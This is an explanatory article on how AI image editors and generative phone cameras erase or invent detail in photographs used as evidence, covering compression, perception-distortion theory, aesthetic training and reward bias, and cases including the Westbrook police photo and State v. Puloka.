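# AI Image Editors That Beautify Photographs Used as Evidence

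## What a photograph used as evidence must preserve, and how AI editors redraw it

An AI image editor is a program that takes a picture and a written request and returns a new picture. Most uses are harmless, such as brightening a holiday photo or putting a plainer background behind a pair of shoes. Problems arise when someone else will use the result to settle a question of fact. Suppose a driver photographs a dented car door in a dim garage and asks an app to brighten the photo for an insurance claim. The app returns a brighter picture in which the door has no dent. The driver didn't ask for the dent to be removed and may not notice that it's gone, and the claims handler, who has only the picture, sees an undamaged door.

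A photograph is used as evidence when someone decides a question of fact from what it shows. This happens in court, but also when a tenant studies a listing to judge whether a flat is damp, a dermatologist compares two photos of a rash, or a police officer reads the serial number off a photographed bicycle frame. A photo taken for another purpose can become evidence later, as when a doctor uses a family portrait to work out when a mole appeared.

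The marks that matter in these cases are mostly small and ugly, the kind people want removed from a portrait or a sales photo. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) tested whether five commercial editing services could preview cosmetic surgery. The requests named the jaw and neck, or the nose, but the dominant failure was "generic beautification": smoothed skin, brightened teeth and slightly enlarged eyes. Beautification here means any unrequested change toward a cleaner, smoother or more attractive picture. The faces were synthetic, and Ilyosbekov gives no count to support calling this failure dominant. Still, smoothing that flatters a surgery patient would remove what a dermatologist needs to see.

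### A working definition of faithfulness

An editor turns a source picture x into an output y, and a mask M marks the pixels that the request allows it to change. The edit is faithful if y equals x at every pixel outside M and, inside M, shows the requested change while keeping every other fact that x showed.

A computer can check the first condition by subtraction. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division to test precise editing. Its program draws scenes of coloured shapes and the one correct result for each requested edit. The pixels that should change form an "edit region", and all the others form a "preservation region". Strict equality is a harsh standard, so *PaintBench* also scores with tolerances, using a colour-difference scale on which values up to 1 are invisible and values above 10 mean plainly different colours. Photographs rarely come with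 a correct answer, so the second condition takes judgement.

The car door shows why the second condition is needed. A request to brighten covers the whole picture, so M is the whole picture and the first condition has nothing to apply to. Suppose the dent has a grey value of 90 and the metal around it 110, on a scale from 0 to 255. Plain brightening adds 40 to both, so the dent remains visible at 130 against 150. An editor that returns 150 across the entire panel also brightens the photo, but it removes the dent. Some existing tests would miss this. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for image editors, the instructions for judging "visual consistency" are to identify the target of the edit, ignore that area, and look for unintended changes elsewhere. Read literally, these instructions leave no area to check when the request is to brighten the whole photo.

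An unfaithful edit can erase a real mark or invent a plausible detail that the scene did not contain. Imaging researchers usually call this kind of invention hallucination. Both errors can occur in the same pixels, since an editor that removes a dent has to draw metal in its place. Erasure makes the viewer miss something real, while invention can create a false lead, such as a wrong character on a number plate that sends the police to the wrong car.

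Neither term implies intent. A seller who tells an app to remove a damp patch from a listing photo is deceiving buyers, and the app is following the request. The driver in the garage deceived nobody and mostly damaged their own claim. In 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, published an altered photograph of seized drugs after an officer used an AI app intending only to add the department's badge. An accident and a fraud can produce identical pixels, so comparing a picture with the original can show that it changed but not why.

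### How an instruction-based editor makes a picture

*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) introduced an early model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. Its training examples were generated with a language model and a text-to-image model. Later editors are much larger, and many work in three stages: an encoder compresses the picture, a generative model produces a new compressed picture, and a decoder turns that into pixels.

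**Compression.** The encoder converts the source into a latent code, a grid of numbers much smaller than the picture. *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor with downloadable weights, turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 16 numbers. Each block holds 192 colour values, so the code has one number for every twelve in the picture.

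Encoding and decoding a picture loses some information. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, measured this loss by encoding and decoding 4,096 pictures without editing them. Their own encoder and decoder reached 31.1 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 levels out of 255. An older encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion reached 25.0 decibels, or about 14 levels.

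Errors of that size hardly show on a painted wall but can matter a great deal in small print, such as a serial number. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that slight distortions of a character's strokes barely change the usual accuracy scores but can make the character unrecognisable. The team's newer encoders shrink pictures by 16 or 32 times per side, instead of the usual 8, and need extra numbers per block and special training on documents to keep text legible.

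Missing detail does not leave a visible gap, either. The encoder in *DA-VAE* (2026) stores fine detail in a separate part of the code. With that part set to zero, the decoder still produced a structurally plausible picture with soft edges and no fine texture, and a viewer would have had no obvious sign that anything was missing. This was a deliberate laboratory test, and a working editor loses far less detail.

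**Generation.** The middle stage is a diffusion or flow model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by small steps. During training, engineers take the code z of a finished picture and blend it with noise ε in some proportion t:

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

The network learns to predict ε − z, the direction from picture to noise. At editing time, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards until t reaches 0. The model repeatedly updates the target, while the encoded source picture and the encoded request stay fixed as conditions (*Rethinking Where to Edit*, 2026). Qwen-Image-Edit also feeds the source and the request as a pair to a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together.

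So an edit is a new generation guided by the source. *Paint-Anything* (2026) uses the same training formula for creating a picture from nothing and for editing one, except that editing attaches the source's code. Batifol and colleagues write the goal as a conditional probability, which in the notation above is p(y | x, c), with c for the request. The editor samples one picture from those that would plausibly answer the request, given the source. Nothing in this procedure copies x into y. The model has learned to reproduce most of x because its training examples mostly did, but a brightened door without a dent is also a plausible answer, and undented doors are far more common in photographs than dented ones. Wang et al. (2026), in *SR-Edit*, attribute unintended changes in irrelevant regions to starting from noise.

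**Decoding.** The decoder then draws every pixel of the output from the new code, even in areas the user didn't mention.

Asking an editor to change nothing tests every stage of the process, because a faithful editor would return the image exactly. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 120 photographs and illustrations through ten such requests in a row. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, photographs ended between 0.70 and 0.81 with the editor FLUX.2 and between 0.43 and 0.46 with Qwen Image 2.0. Ten rounds exaggerate the change a claimant would cause by editing a photograph once. In the two models they analysed in detail, the generative stage was mainly responsible for changes in colour, tone and overall structure, which built up from round to round. Encoding and decoding the image added a steadier error that affected fine detail more.

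A better encoder would therefore solve only part of the problem. *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the difference between a picture and its reconstruction alongside the usual code, so that decoding returns the original exactly. The method was tested on generating pictures. An editor built on it would still have to produce a new code from noise, so exact storage would help only if the model also reproduced the stored detail.

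### Conventional tools compared

A crop keeps a rectangle of pixels and discards the rest. An exposure slider applies one formula to every pixel, and a clone tool copies pixels from one spot the user picks over another. All three can destroy evidence. The crop may leave the dent out of the frame, a heavy exposure change can turn both the dent and the door pure white, and people have long used clone tools to hide things. But the user chose the operation that caused the loss, and an examiner with the original and the settings could repeat it, whereas the user of a generative editor chooses only the words of the prompt.

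AI editors do poorly even on simple edits. In the *PaintBench* tests, the best of eleven models scored 28.5% on cropping and 12.3% on a group of tasks covering brightness changes, greyscale conversion and colour inversion, all of which an ordinary paint program does easily. The score reflects both failed edits and damage elsewhere in the image, which was widespread. For the largest edits, the models typically altered one to eight times the necessary area, and for edits smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, 50 to 1,400 times. On a canvas of about a million pixels, a thousand times an area just under that limit is nearly the whole picture. The test images were flat shapes on plain or striped backgrounds, the scoring was strict, and newer versions of the leading models have since come out. The results show that editors do not carry out pixel operations exactly, but the tests did not measure how often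 dents disappear from photographs.

Zhao and Brown (2026), in *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement*, studied requests much like the driver's to adjust tone and brighten dark scenes in photographs. The outputs looked good but differed from the source in four ways. Objects shifted or warped slightly, fine texture changed (especially in faces and text), new content such as clouds or extra people appeared, and the resolution was lower than the camera's. Zhao and Brown give examples of these failures but don't count them, and say that measuring them at scale remains difficult.

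### Changes that begin in the camera

An editor changes a picture when somebody asks, but a camera processes it before the file exists, usually without any request. A phone's image signal processor, the hardware that turns sensor readings into a photo, removes noise, balances colour, sharpens, and enlarges the picture when the user zooms. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) explains that older signal-processing methods often alter colour and tone but were not designed to create content, while newer modules, trained to produce sharp and pleasing results, can create it.

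In examples from Masud and colleagues, generative zoom changed the letters R and M on a number plate to A and N, and altered the gaze and teeth in a face. Brightening a dark scene made a QR code unreadable. They note that a picture with an altered plate could be used as evidence against someone whose car has the plate number the software invented. They picked some of the text examples by hand, and their experiments used public enhancement models and datasets because images from inside a phone's processor are hard to obtain. They consider most invented detail benign, such as sharper edges and texture. It is unknown how often ordinary phone photos contain harmful invented detail.

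Restoration is the repair of a degraded picture by denoising, deblurring or enlarging, either in the camera or years later on a computer. The definition of faithfulness is harder to apply to restoration than to other edits. When a user asks for a brighter picture, the source still shows what the scene contained, but a user who asks for a sharper one wants detail that the source lacks. A blurred number plate, for example, may match several registrations. Zhao and Brown leave enlargement and deblurring out of their method for this reason. Software that returns sharp characters has picked one possible registration, and the sharp result hides the fact that others were possible.

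On current phones, taking a photo is already hard to separate from restoring it. Simons and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Samsung could follow Pixel’s Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer* that Google, HONOR and vivo rely on generative AI for long-range zoom. In unreleased code for Samsung's Gallery app, they also found a similar tool that would work on photos already taken. Apple, by contrast, has an optional iPhone mode that signs the sensor's data, according to Slashdot's *Apple's New iPhone Camera Mode Promises to Prove Your Photo Isn't AI* (2026).

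Comparing y with x can therefore show only whether the edited picture is faithful to its source, and the source may already differ from the scene. If generative zoom put the wrong letters on a license plate, a perfectly faithful brightening will keep them.

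## Theory: why image models remove dents, scars and stains

An image model can remove a mark from either a blurred or a clear photograph. A blurred source may not show whether a door has a scratch, so any sharp output is partly a guess. Editors also sometimes paint over a dent that the source plainly shows, even though no detail is missing. The theory for blurred sources is well developed. The removal of plainly visible damage has four suspected causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

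### What a blurred source allows

Suppose a photo of a car door is so blurred that a thin scratch would leave only a faint smear. Suppose also that 2% of such doors have a scratch, and that the smear in the photo is three times as likely to appear on a scratched door as on an unscratched one. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds of a scratch, 2 to 98, by three to get 6 to 98. The probability of a scratch is then 6/104, or about 5.8%.

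Software that must return a single picture has three obvious options. It can return the average of all the pictures that fit the source, weighted by their probability. If a real scratch is 40 grey levels darker than the paint, the average shows a line about 2.3 levels darker, which nobody would notice. It can return the most probable picture, which has no scratch. Or it can draw one plausible picture at random, and a crisp scratch then appears about 6 times in 100.

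None of these helps a claims handler. Imagine 10,000 doors with the same smear, of which 577 have a scratch. Choosing the most probable picture for each door erases all 577. Choosing at random among the plausible pictures puts scratches on about 577 doors, so the total is right, but the smear doesn't show which doors are scratched. Only about 33 of the added scratches land on doors that really have one. The other 544 are false, and 544 real scratches disappear.

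The most probable picture would show a scratch only if the blur were more than 49 times as likely to come from a scratched door as from a clean one. The ratio needed is even higher, because scratches differ in position, length and depth. Their total probability is spread over thousands of different pictures, while clean doors look much alike.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) demonstrated a similar effect in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, using pictures made of 100 small tiles. They drew the tiles from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise, and computed two kinds of best estimate of the originals. The first, an average of the possible originals, was blurry. The second, the most probable original, was blank for more and more tiles as the noise rose, although only about one tile in eleven was blank to begin with. This happens because the blanks are all the same picture, so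 their probabilities add together, while each handwritten digit is a different picture with only its own small probability.

A trained model learns the starting figure of 2% from its training pictures. If they include no scratched doors, the model is unlikely to draw a scratch, even when the smear suggests one. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about medical imaging, where even a large dataset may lack rare abnormalities. It adds that no later processing can recover a detail that the device failed to measure.

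### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored picture X̂ and the true one X, written E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ can be any measure of difference. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored pictures, taken as a population, resemble natural ones. They express it as a distance d between two probability distributions, which is zero when nobody could tell the two populations apart. The best realism possible at a given level of distortion D is

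P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

where the minimum runs over every method that works from the degraded picture alone. P(D) never rises as D grows, and for most common distances the curve is convex. A method already on the curve can therefore become more accurate only by looking less natural, and the exchange is harshest at the two ends.

Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, and a random draw has exactly twice the minimum. In the scratched door example, if 1 stands for a scratch and 0 for none, the average answer has a mean squared error of 0.054 and the random draw has about twice that, 0.109. Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photos fourfold. None combined very low distortion with very natural results, and among the programs closest to the limit, the more accurate ones looked less natural.

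Later work made the curve exact for squared error and one particular distance between distributions, the Wasserstein-2 distance. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the formula, which Freirich and colleagues derived in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021):

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

Here D* is the error of the average answer and P* is its distance from natural pictures. The added error grows with the square of the gap closed, so the first steps toward realism add little. Closing a tenth of the gap adds 1% of the error that closing all of it would add, and closing half adds 25%.

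Two other extensions matter for evidence. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added the error rate of a classifier applied to the restored picture and proved that distortion, unnaturalness and classification error cannot all be minimized at once. Deciding whether a door has a scratch is a classification, so software tuned for low distortion and a natural look may serve that decision badly. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, measured the spread of the possible errors instead of their average size. They proved that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty already present in the problem, which is zero if the source determines the scene completely.

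"Perception" in these proofs means realism, not attractiveness. A perfectly realistic restorer would show scratches, scars and stains as often as real photographs do, but often on the wrong doors and faces. The theory explains why restoration erases and invents marks, but it does not predict that pictures will become prettier than the real world.

In practice, restoration software still tends to make images too smooth. For *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 56 people rate 7,080 pictures from 20 models. On a scale from −3 (far too little detail) to +3 (far too much), most scores fell between −2 and −1. Only diffusion models and general image generators sometimes added too much detail. Yin and colleagues hypothesise that the models are biased toward common patterns, and that many diffusion methods tend toward smooth output because it contains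 fewer visible mistakes. The raters judged the general level of detail and did not assess whether particular marks survived.

### Visible damage: loss in the latent code

In the garage photograph from the previous section, the dent is 20 grey levels darker than the metal around it. The source photograph clearly shows the dent, so the trade-off does not make an error unavoidable. But an editor works from a compressed encoding of the photograph, which may have lost the dent.

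Encoding and decoding an image can blur thin marks even when nothing is edited. *Efficient Scene-Text Refinement via Pixel-Space Grouped Image Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the encoders of Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image and found that a character about 20 pixels high became hard to recognise after this process. A hairline scratch is no thicker than the strokes of such a character. The loss also carries over into edits. *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025) compared editors built on different codes with the same training budget. The editor whose code reconstructed pictures poorly changed faces and other details, while one with a more accurate code kept them consistent with the source.

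Compression is a poor explanation for a missing dent, though. A dent 200 pixels across covers 625 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, far too many for compression to lose its outline. Compression also doesn't preserve attractive details over flaws, and blurs eyelashes as readily as scratches. Liu and colleagues also found that editing a full picture shifted its background colours more than encoding and decoding did.

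### Training pictures chosen for their looks

Developers often select training pictures partly by appearance. *ImgEdit* (2025), a dataset for training editors, starts with LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of attractive web pictures, and keeps only large pictures with an aesthetic score above 4.75, which leaves 600,000. *X2Edit* (2025) keeps only source pictures with high aesthetic scores and scores pictures for aesthetics again after editing. *VINS-120K* (2026) uses a similar filter, meant to bring the data closer to human visual preferences.

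A filter like this could make pictures of damage rarer. Suppose it passes 40% of pictures of clean doors but only 10% of pictures of scratched ones. The share of scratched doors would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and the probability of a scratch in the blurred photo would fall from 5.8% to 1.5%. These pass rates are invented. The filters are documented, but it is a guess that they discard many pictures of damaged things.

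Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) report a result that counts against the simplest version of that guess. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, they altered facial features one at a time and recorded how the scores from various models changed. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor showed no clear pattern. Its score correlated most strongly with blond hair (0.37), and attractiveness was not among its five strongest correlates. A high aesthetic score may depend more on lighting and composition than on whether the subject has flaws.

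Better evidence that clean training pictures lead to erasure comes from factory inspection. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) studied diffusion models trained only on pictures of undamaged products. Inspection software uses such a model to reconstruct a photo of a new item, then treats differences between the photo and the reconstruction as possible defects. The method depends on the model removing damage, and *SurvAD* measured how much it removes.

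Each step of the reconstruction mixes the current picture with the model's estimate of a clean one. If the step keeps a share ρ of the current picture, and the estimate retains a share r of the defect, the strength of the defect is multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ) r

With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.34, for example, one step leaves 67% of the defect. At the noisiest step, the main model's estimate retained 34% of an artificial defect but 84% of an ordinary detail in the same place. At the last step, it retained 95% and 99%, respectively. The model therefore weakened damage more than other detail. After five steps, artificial defects kept about 58% of their strength and real ones about 79%. With another model, GLAD, artificial defects kept only about 23%.

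This is direct evidence that a model can make damage look more normal because it has learned only from undamaged things. It does not establish how large the effect is in a commercial editor. The inspection models had no damaged items in their training data, and their purpose is repair. An editor's training data contain some damage, and the editor receives the source image as a guide to what to keep.

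### Pairs in which the edited picture is cleaner

Instruction-based editors learn from before-and-after pairs. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey of the field, lists "utility tasks", edits intended to improve image quality, as one of five standard types. In pairs for these tasks, the second picture is cleaner by design. *Unlocking the Potential of Image Editing via Concept Scaling and Dense Supervision* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 12 million pairs covering more than 1,000 kinds of edit, including some unrelated to cleaning, such as changes of gesture, facial expression and artistic style.

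Training on before-and-after pairs of images labelled "remove the stain" should teach a model to remove stains on request. But if cleaning edits far outnumber edits that add damage, the model might also learn that the second picture is usually cleaner, whatever the request.

Unrequested tidying can also spread from one editor to the next, because existing editors produce many of the "after" pictures that new ones train on. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEdit-12M*, used Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext and others to make these pictures. A vision-language model then graded each pair from 1 to 3 on three counts. A pair needed a 3 for following the instruction, but only a 2 for consistency with the original. If an editor changed the sofa as asked but also cleaned the wall behind it, the pair could therefore pass, and the next model would be trained to treat the result as correct. Chen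 and colleagues report that 85% of the data scored 3 on every count, so only a small share of pairs could have passed this way, provided the grader detects small changes.

Training pairs may not be the main cause. Most edits change a small part of the picture, so, as Cui and colleagues point out, most of the training signal teaches the model to copy. They consider this inefficient and put several edits into each pair so that the model devotes more of its capacity to making changes. This improved their benchmark scores but could conceivably make the model worse at leaving things alone. Some filters also work against tidying. For example, *EditReward* (2025), a scoring model for edits, tends to give high scores to clean, localised changes and low scores to pairs with invented content. The idea that cleaning pairs cause unrequested cleaning remains a conjecture, and testing it would require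 training the same editor with and without them.

### Training on preferences

After the main training, developers often tune a model toward pictures that people prefer. Raters compare two pictures, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred one a higher score. Tuning then raises the average score, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses such a penalty and criticises the usual practice of combining several kinds of judgement into one score. With a single score, a gain in beauty can outweigh a loss of faithfulness.

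If p(y) is the probability of a picture before tuning, the ideal result of tuning is

p*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

For any candidate distribution q, the average reward minus β times the divergence of q from p equals a constant minus β times the divergence of q from p*, so it is largest when q is p*. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for guidance, a way of steering a model toward its prompt without retraining, and notes that reward tuning aims at the same solution. Real training only approximates that solution.

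Suppose an editor is equally likely to return the door with or without its dent, and the reward model scores the clean door 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of a clean door are multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, and the share of dented doors drops from 50% to about 12%.

An editor with a clear source should be more likely to keep the dent before tuning. If it initially keeps the dent in 95% of edits, the same reward lowers that to 72%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the dent survives in fewer than one in a thousand edits. A reward cannot produce a picture that had zero probability before tuning, so preference training amplifies a tendency to tidy that already existed for some other reason.

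Mannering and colleagues provide the best evidence that reward models favour beauty. They asked 47 people to rank pictures of faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked about image quality. Reward models trained on human choices behave similarly. In a test of altered facial features, attractiveness was the strongest correlate of the score for four of five models, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its raters' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste.

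The bias can override a request. Mannering and colleagues asked image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the starting noise to raise the images' score from one of the reward models. With the generator PixArt-α, the average attractiveness score from a separate classifier rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other studies report related biases. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), optimising pictures for two common reward models made people of varied backgrounds converge on White faces. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic standards in image generation, found that reward models penalised pictures that faithfully followed prompts for unconventional aesthetics. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) is the closest to editing, as it trained models that fill in missing parts of a picture. These models picked up the reward models' biases, and one began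 making pictures that were too bright, with unnaturally vivid colours and overly intricate detail.

However, people do not always prefer edits that erase marks. *BeautyGRPO* (2026), a face-retouching model trained on aesthetic preferences, removes blemishes but keeps moles and pores. General editors such as Nano Banana tended to treat moles as defects. When 100 people saw each original portrait beside five retouched versions, they chose BeautyGRPO's 63% of the time and Nano Banana's about 10%. The moles may not explain this preference, but these raters could at least notice when one was missing, whereas Mannering's participants had no original for comparison.

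Studies have established that reward models have an aesthetic bias and that models trained on them acquire it. That this bias also removes dents from doors is still inferred from results on faces and newly generated pictures. Beautification in finished editors can't confirm it, because the beautification could have several causes. For instance, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62–71% of edited portraits, which could reflect the training pictures, the rewards or both.

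Testing the same editor on photographs of dented doors before and after preference tuning would show how much of the erasure comes from the rewards and how much was already there. Mannering and colleagues ran a similar before-and-after comparison on image generators, and the faces became more attractive as tuning went on.

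## Case reports: police photographs, news pictures and a court exhibit

Between July 2025 and January 2026, AI software erased or invented marks, as theory predicts it sometimes will, in four pictures that police, a senator and a news channel showed to the public as genuine. In a 2024 murder prosecution in Washington State, defence lawyers openly offered an AI-enhanced video as evidence, and experts testified about how the software had changed it.

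### A photograph of seized drugs

In July 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, apologised for a photograph it had posted on Facebook. The photograph showed a countertop with bags of white powder, a scale, a spoon and other paraphernalia seized from a house where police had arrested six people. An officer had asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to the photograph, according to Womack in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*.

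ChatGPT added the badge and redrew much of the rest of the photograph. Bangor Daily News reported that the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" on the packaging turned into gibberish, some packages shrank, and other items disappeared. Hundreds of commenters noticed the malformed text and muddled lines and suspected AI.

The department at first denied it. In a second post it suggested that the packaging was probably foreign, and that whoever made it might have used AI to design a knock-off label. Within hours it deleted both posts and published the unaltered photo, after the officer had shown the original to Captain Steven Goldberg and they had both seen the differences. Goldberg told Womack that nobody in the department had known ChatGPT could alter a picture like this.

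The request covered only the patch of countertop where the badge would go, so the changes elsewhere, including the missing items and false lettering, were off-target. The labels were legible in the original, so ChatGPT did not have to guess at them. Compression can garble small print, but it would not remove whole objects. Neither newspaper gave the exact wording of the request, so it is hard to say more about the cause.

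The denial is the most troubling part of the case for anyone who relies on photographs. The department had seized the packages and one of its officers had the original photo, yet its leaders assumed that the gibberish was really printed on the drugs. A claims handler or juror, who has neither the object nor the original photo, could make the same mistake even more easily.

The photo was for publicity, and neither newspaper reported any effect on the criminal cases. Goldberg said the department would stop using AI for social media posts. Its chief, Sean Lally, said it would stop posting pictures of evidence and would update a social media policy written before AI tools were common.

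### Sharpened pictures of a suspect and a shooting

On 10 September 2025, someone shot and killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. The FBI published grainy photos of a person of interest, and people soon used AI to make clearer versions. CBS News found that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced altered "enhancements" of the FBI's photos, and that the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah had reposted one. The office described it on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect" than those in the media, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

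DW compared the picture with the FBI's. The man's skin had become waxy and free of wrinkles, his cap carried a meaningless symbol, and the flag on his T-shirt was distorted. His wristwatch and a person in black trousers behind him were not in the original. The sheriff's office later posted an update saying that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced and distorted the clothing and facial features. Members of the public would use those details to recognise someone.

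Police arrested a 22-year-old man on 12 September. Many people online compared his mugshot with the AI picture, saw differences in the ears, mouth and facial structure, and concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong man. Here the invented detail cast doubt on an arrest, but it can also implicate an innocent person, as with a false number plate.

CBS News also found an AI-enhanced version of the FBI's material in which the suspect looked much older than 22, while another enhanced version had shown him without wrinkles. DW's staff made their own version with ChatGPT, and it also looked sharper and more detailed than the original, so the problem was not confined to Grok.

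In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos were blurry at the crucial moment, and somebody used AI to sharpen a frame from one. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the result with the real footage. The general shapes matched, but in the AI version a kneeling agent had no head or hands, a leg had merged with a gun on the ground, and the sole of a boot looked like a jagged rock.

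Thousands of people shared the frame anyway. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a speech in the US Senate, and his office acknowledged the mistake the next day. A spokesperson told AFP that staff had used a widely circulated picture and only realised afterwards that it had been edited (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026). Some people who saw the sharpened frame claimed that Pretti held a weapon in his right hand, but verified footage showed a phone. Federal and local authorities had given conflicting accounts of whether he had brandished a gun, so mistaking the phone for a weapon could mislead viewers about a disputed fact.

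AFP describes an even more extreme use of the same tools after another fatal shooting in Minneapolis that month. In dozens of posts, people shared AI pictures, claiming to "unmask" the agent responsible. A picture of a masked man contains very little information about the covered part of his face, so the software must have invented nearly all of that part.

An unknown person used an AI model to improve the quality of a poor copy of Pretti's official Department of Veterans Affairs staff photo. The copy was a photo of a photo. In the result, Pretti had broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose, and the embroidered text on his shirt was garbled. The news channel MS NOW broadcast this version, and the Daily Mail and International Business Times also ran it, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets*. Critics accused MS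 NOW of making Pretti more handsome. The channel told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had found the picture online and had not known it had been edited.

This is the clearest example of beautification among the four pictures, although the request is unknown and may have been for more than sharpening. No court or investigator needed the portrait as evidence. The harm was that viewers saw an inaccurate likeness and then suspected journalists of altering it deliberately.

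The people who published the two Pretti pictures and the picture of the Kirk suspect had not made the edits and probably did not know what the source looked like, so warning them to be careful with AI tools would not have helped much.

### State v. Puloka: what the software did to the video

In 2021 a shooting at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, killed three people. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with murder. He claimed self-defence and said a bystander's iPhone video would show him trying to calm the situation. The clip was about ten seconds long, blurred and low-resolution. The unaltered version was already in evidence, but his lawyers also wanted the jury to see a sharper version.

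They hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and film-maker who had worked with video since 1993. He enhanced seven videos, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. For the ten-second clip, he used a Topaz Labs program that enlarges and sharpens video with machine learning, then Adobe's Premiere Pro. He testified that the original was fuzzy, with "blocky" edges, and that the Topaz program added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He acknowledged having no forensic training. He did not know what videos the model was trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

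Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified for the state. He had appeared in court about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, which restates the court's findings of fact, gives his main criticisms. The enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals. Objects had changed shape and colour, and the program had removed visible traces of compression from individual frames.

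The 16-fold increase means that the jury would see about 15 added pixels for every one the camera recorded. Any enlargement to that size adds as many, including by the methods Fredericks approved of. The important difference between methods is where the new values come from. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have grey values of 90 and 110, and an analyst enlarges the picture four times in each direction. The nearest-neighbour method copies each value, producing a visible step from a block of 90s to a block of 110s. Bilinear enlargement fills the gap with a ramp of 95, 100 and 105. Bicubic enlargement draws a smoother curve through a wider group of pixels. Any analyst can repeat these calculations, because a published formula derives every new value from recorded ones. A trained model, by contrast, might draw a thin dark line between the two pixels because similar edges in its training videos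 had one.

Fredericks cited guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body whose members include federal, state and local law-enforcement agencies. The guidance recommends the nearest-neighbour method for small objects because it limits distortion of shapes that cover only a few pixels. The result looks blocky, which accurately reflects how little the camera recorded.

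The blocky edges in the original also contained information. Compressed video stores some frames whole and builds others partly from neighbouring frames, so a visible detail may come from an earlier or later moment. Analysts use traces of the compression to work out which details belong to which frame. In ten seconds of gunfight footage, that could show who moved first. Racherbaeumer had treated the blocks as a visual flaw and removed them, and Fredericks testified that the enhancement made this analysis impossible.

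Fredericks' testimony established that the program changed the video, but the published accounts do not identify a hand or a weapon that it got wrong. The judge had to decide whether the defence had shown that the method was reliable, not whether the enhanced clip misrepresented the shooting.

### The court's reasoning

Washington courts apply the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a party offering evidence from a novel scientific method to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Judge Leroy McCullough held that AI enhancement of video was novel in a criminal trial, so Puloka's lawyers had to show this acceptance.

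The result then depended on whose acceptance counted. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that film-makers' wide use of the Topaz program did not persuade the judge. He chose forensic video analysts as the relevant community. Fredericks had explained that an analyst has to protect the integrity of the image, while a production editor wants a smoother and more attractive product. Film-makers' approval shows that the program makes good-looking video, but it is not evidence that the added detail is true, because a film audience has no reason to check.

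The judge found that forensic analysts, the relevant community, had not peer-reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence cited no appellate decision or publication that approved AI-enhanced video for trials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

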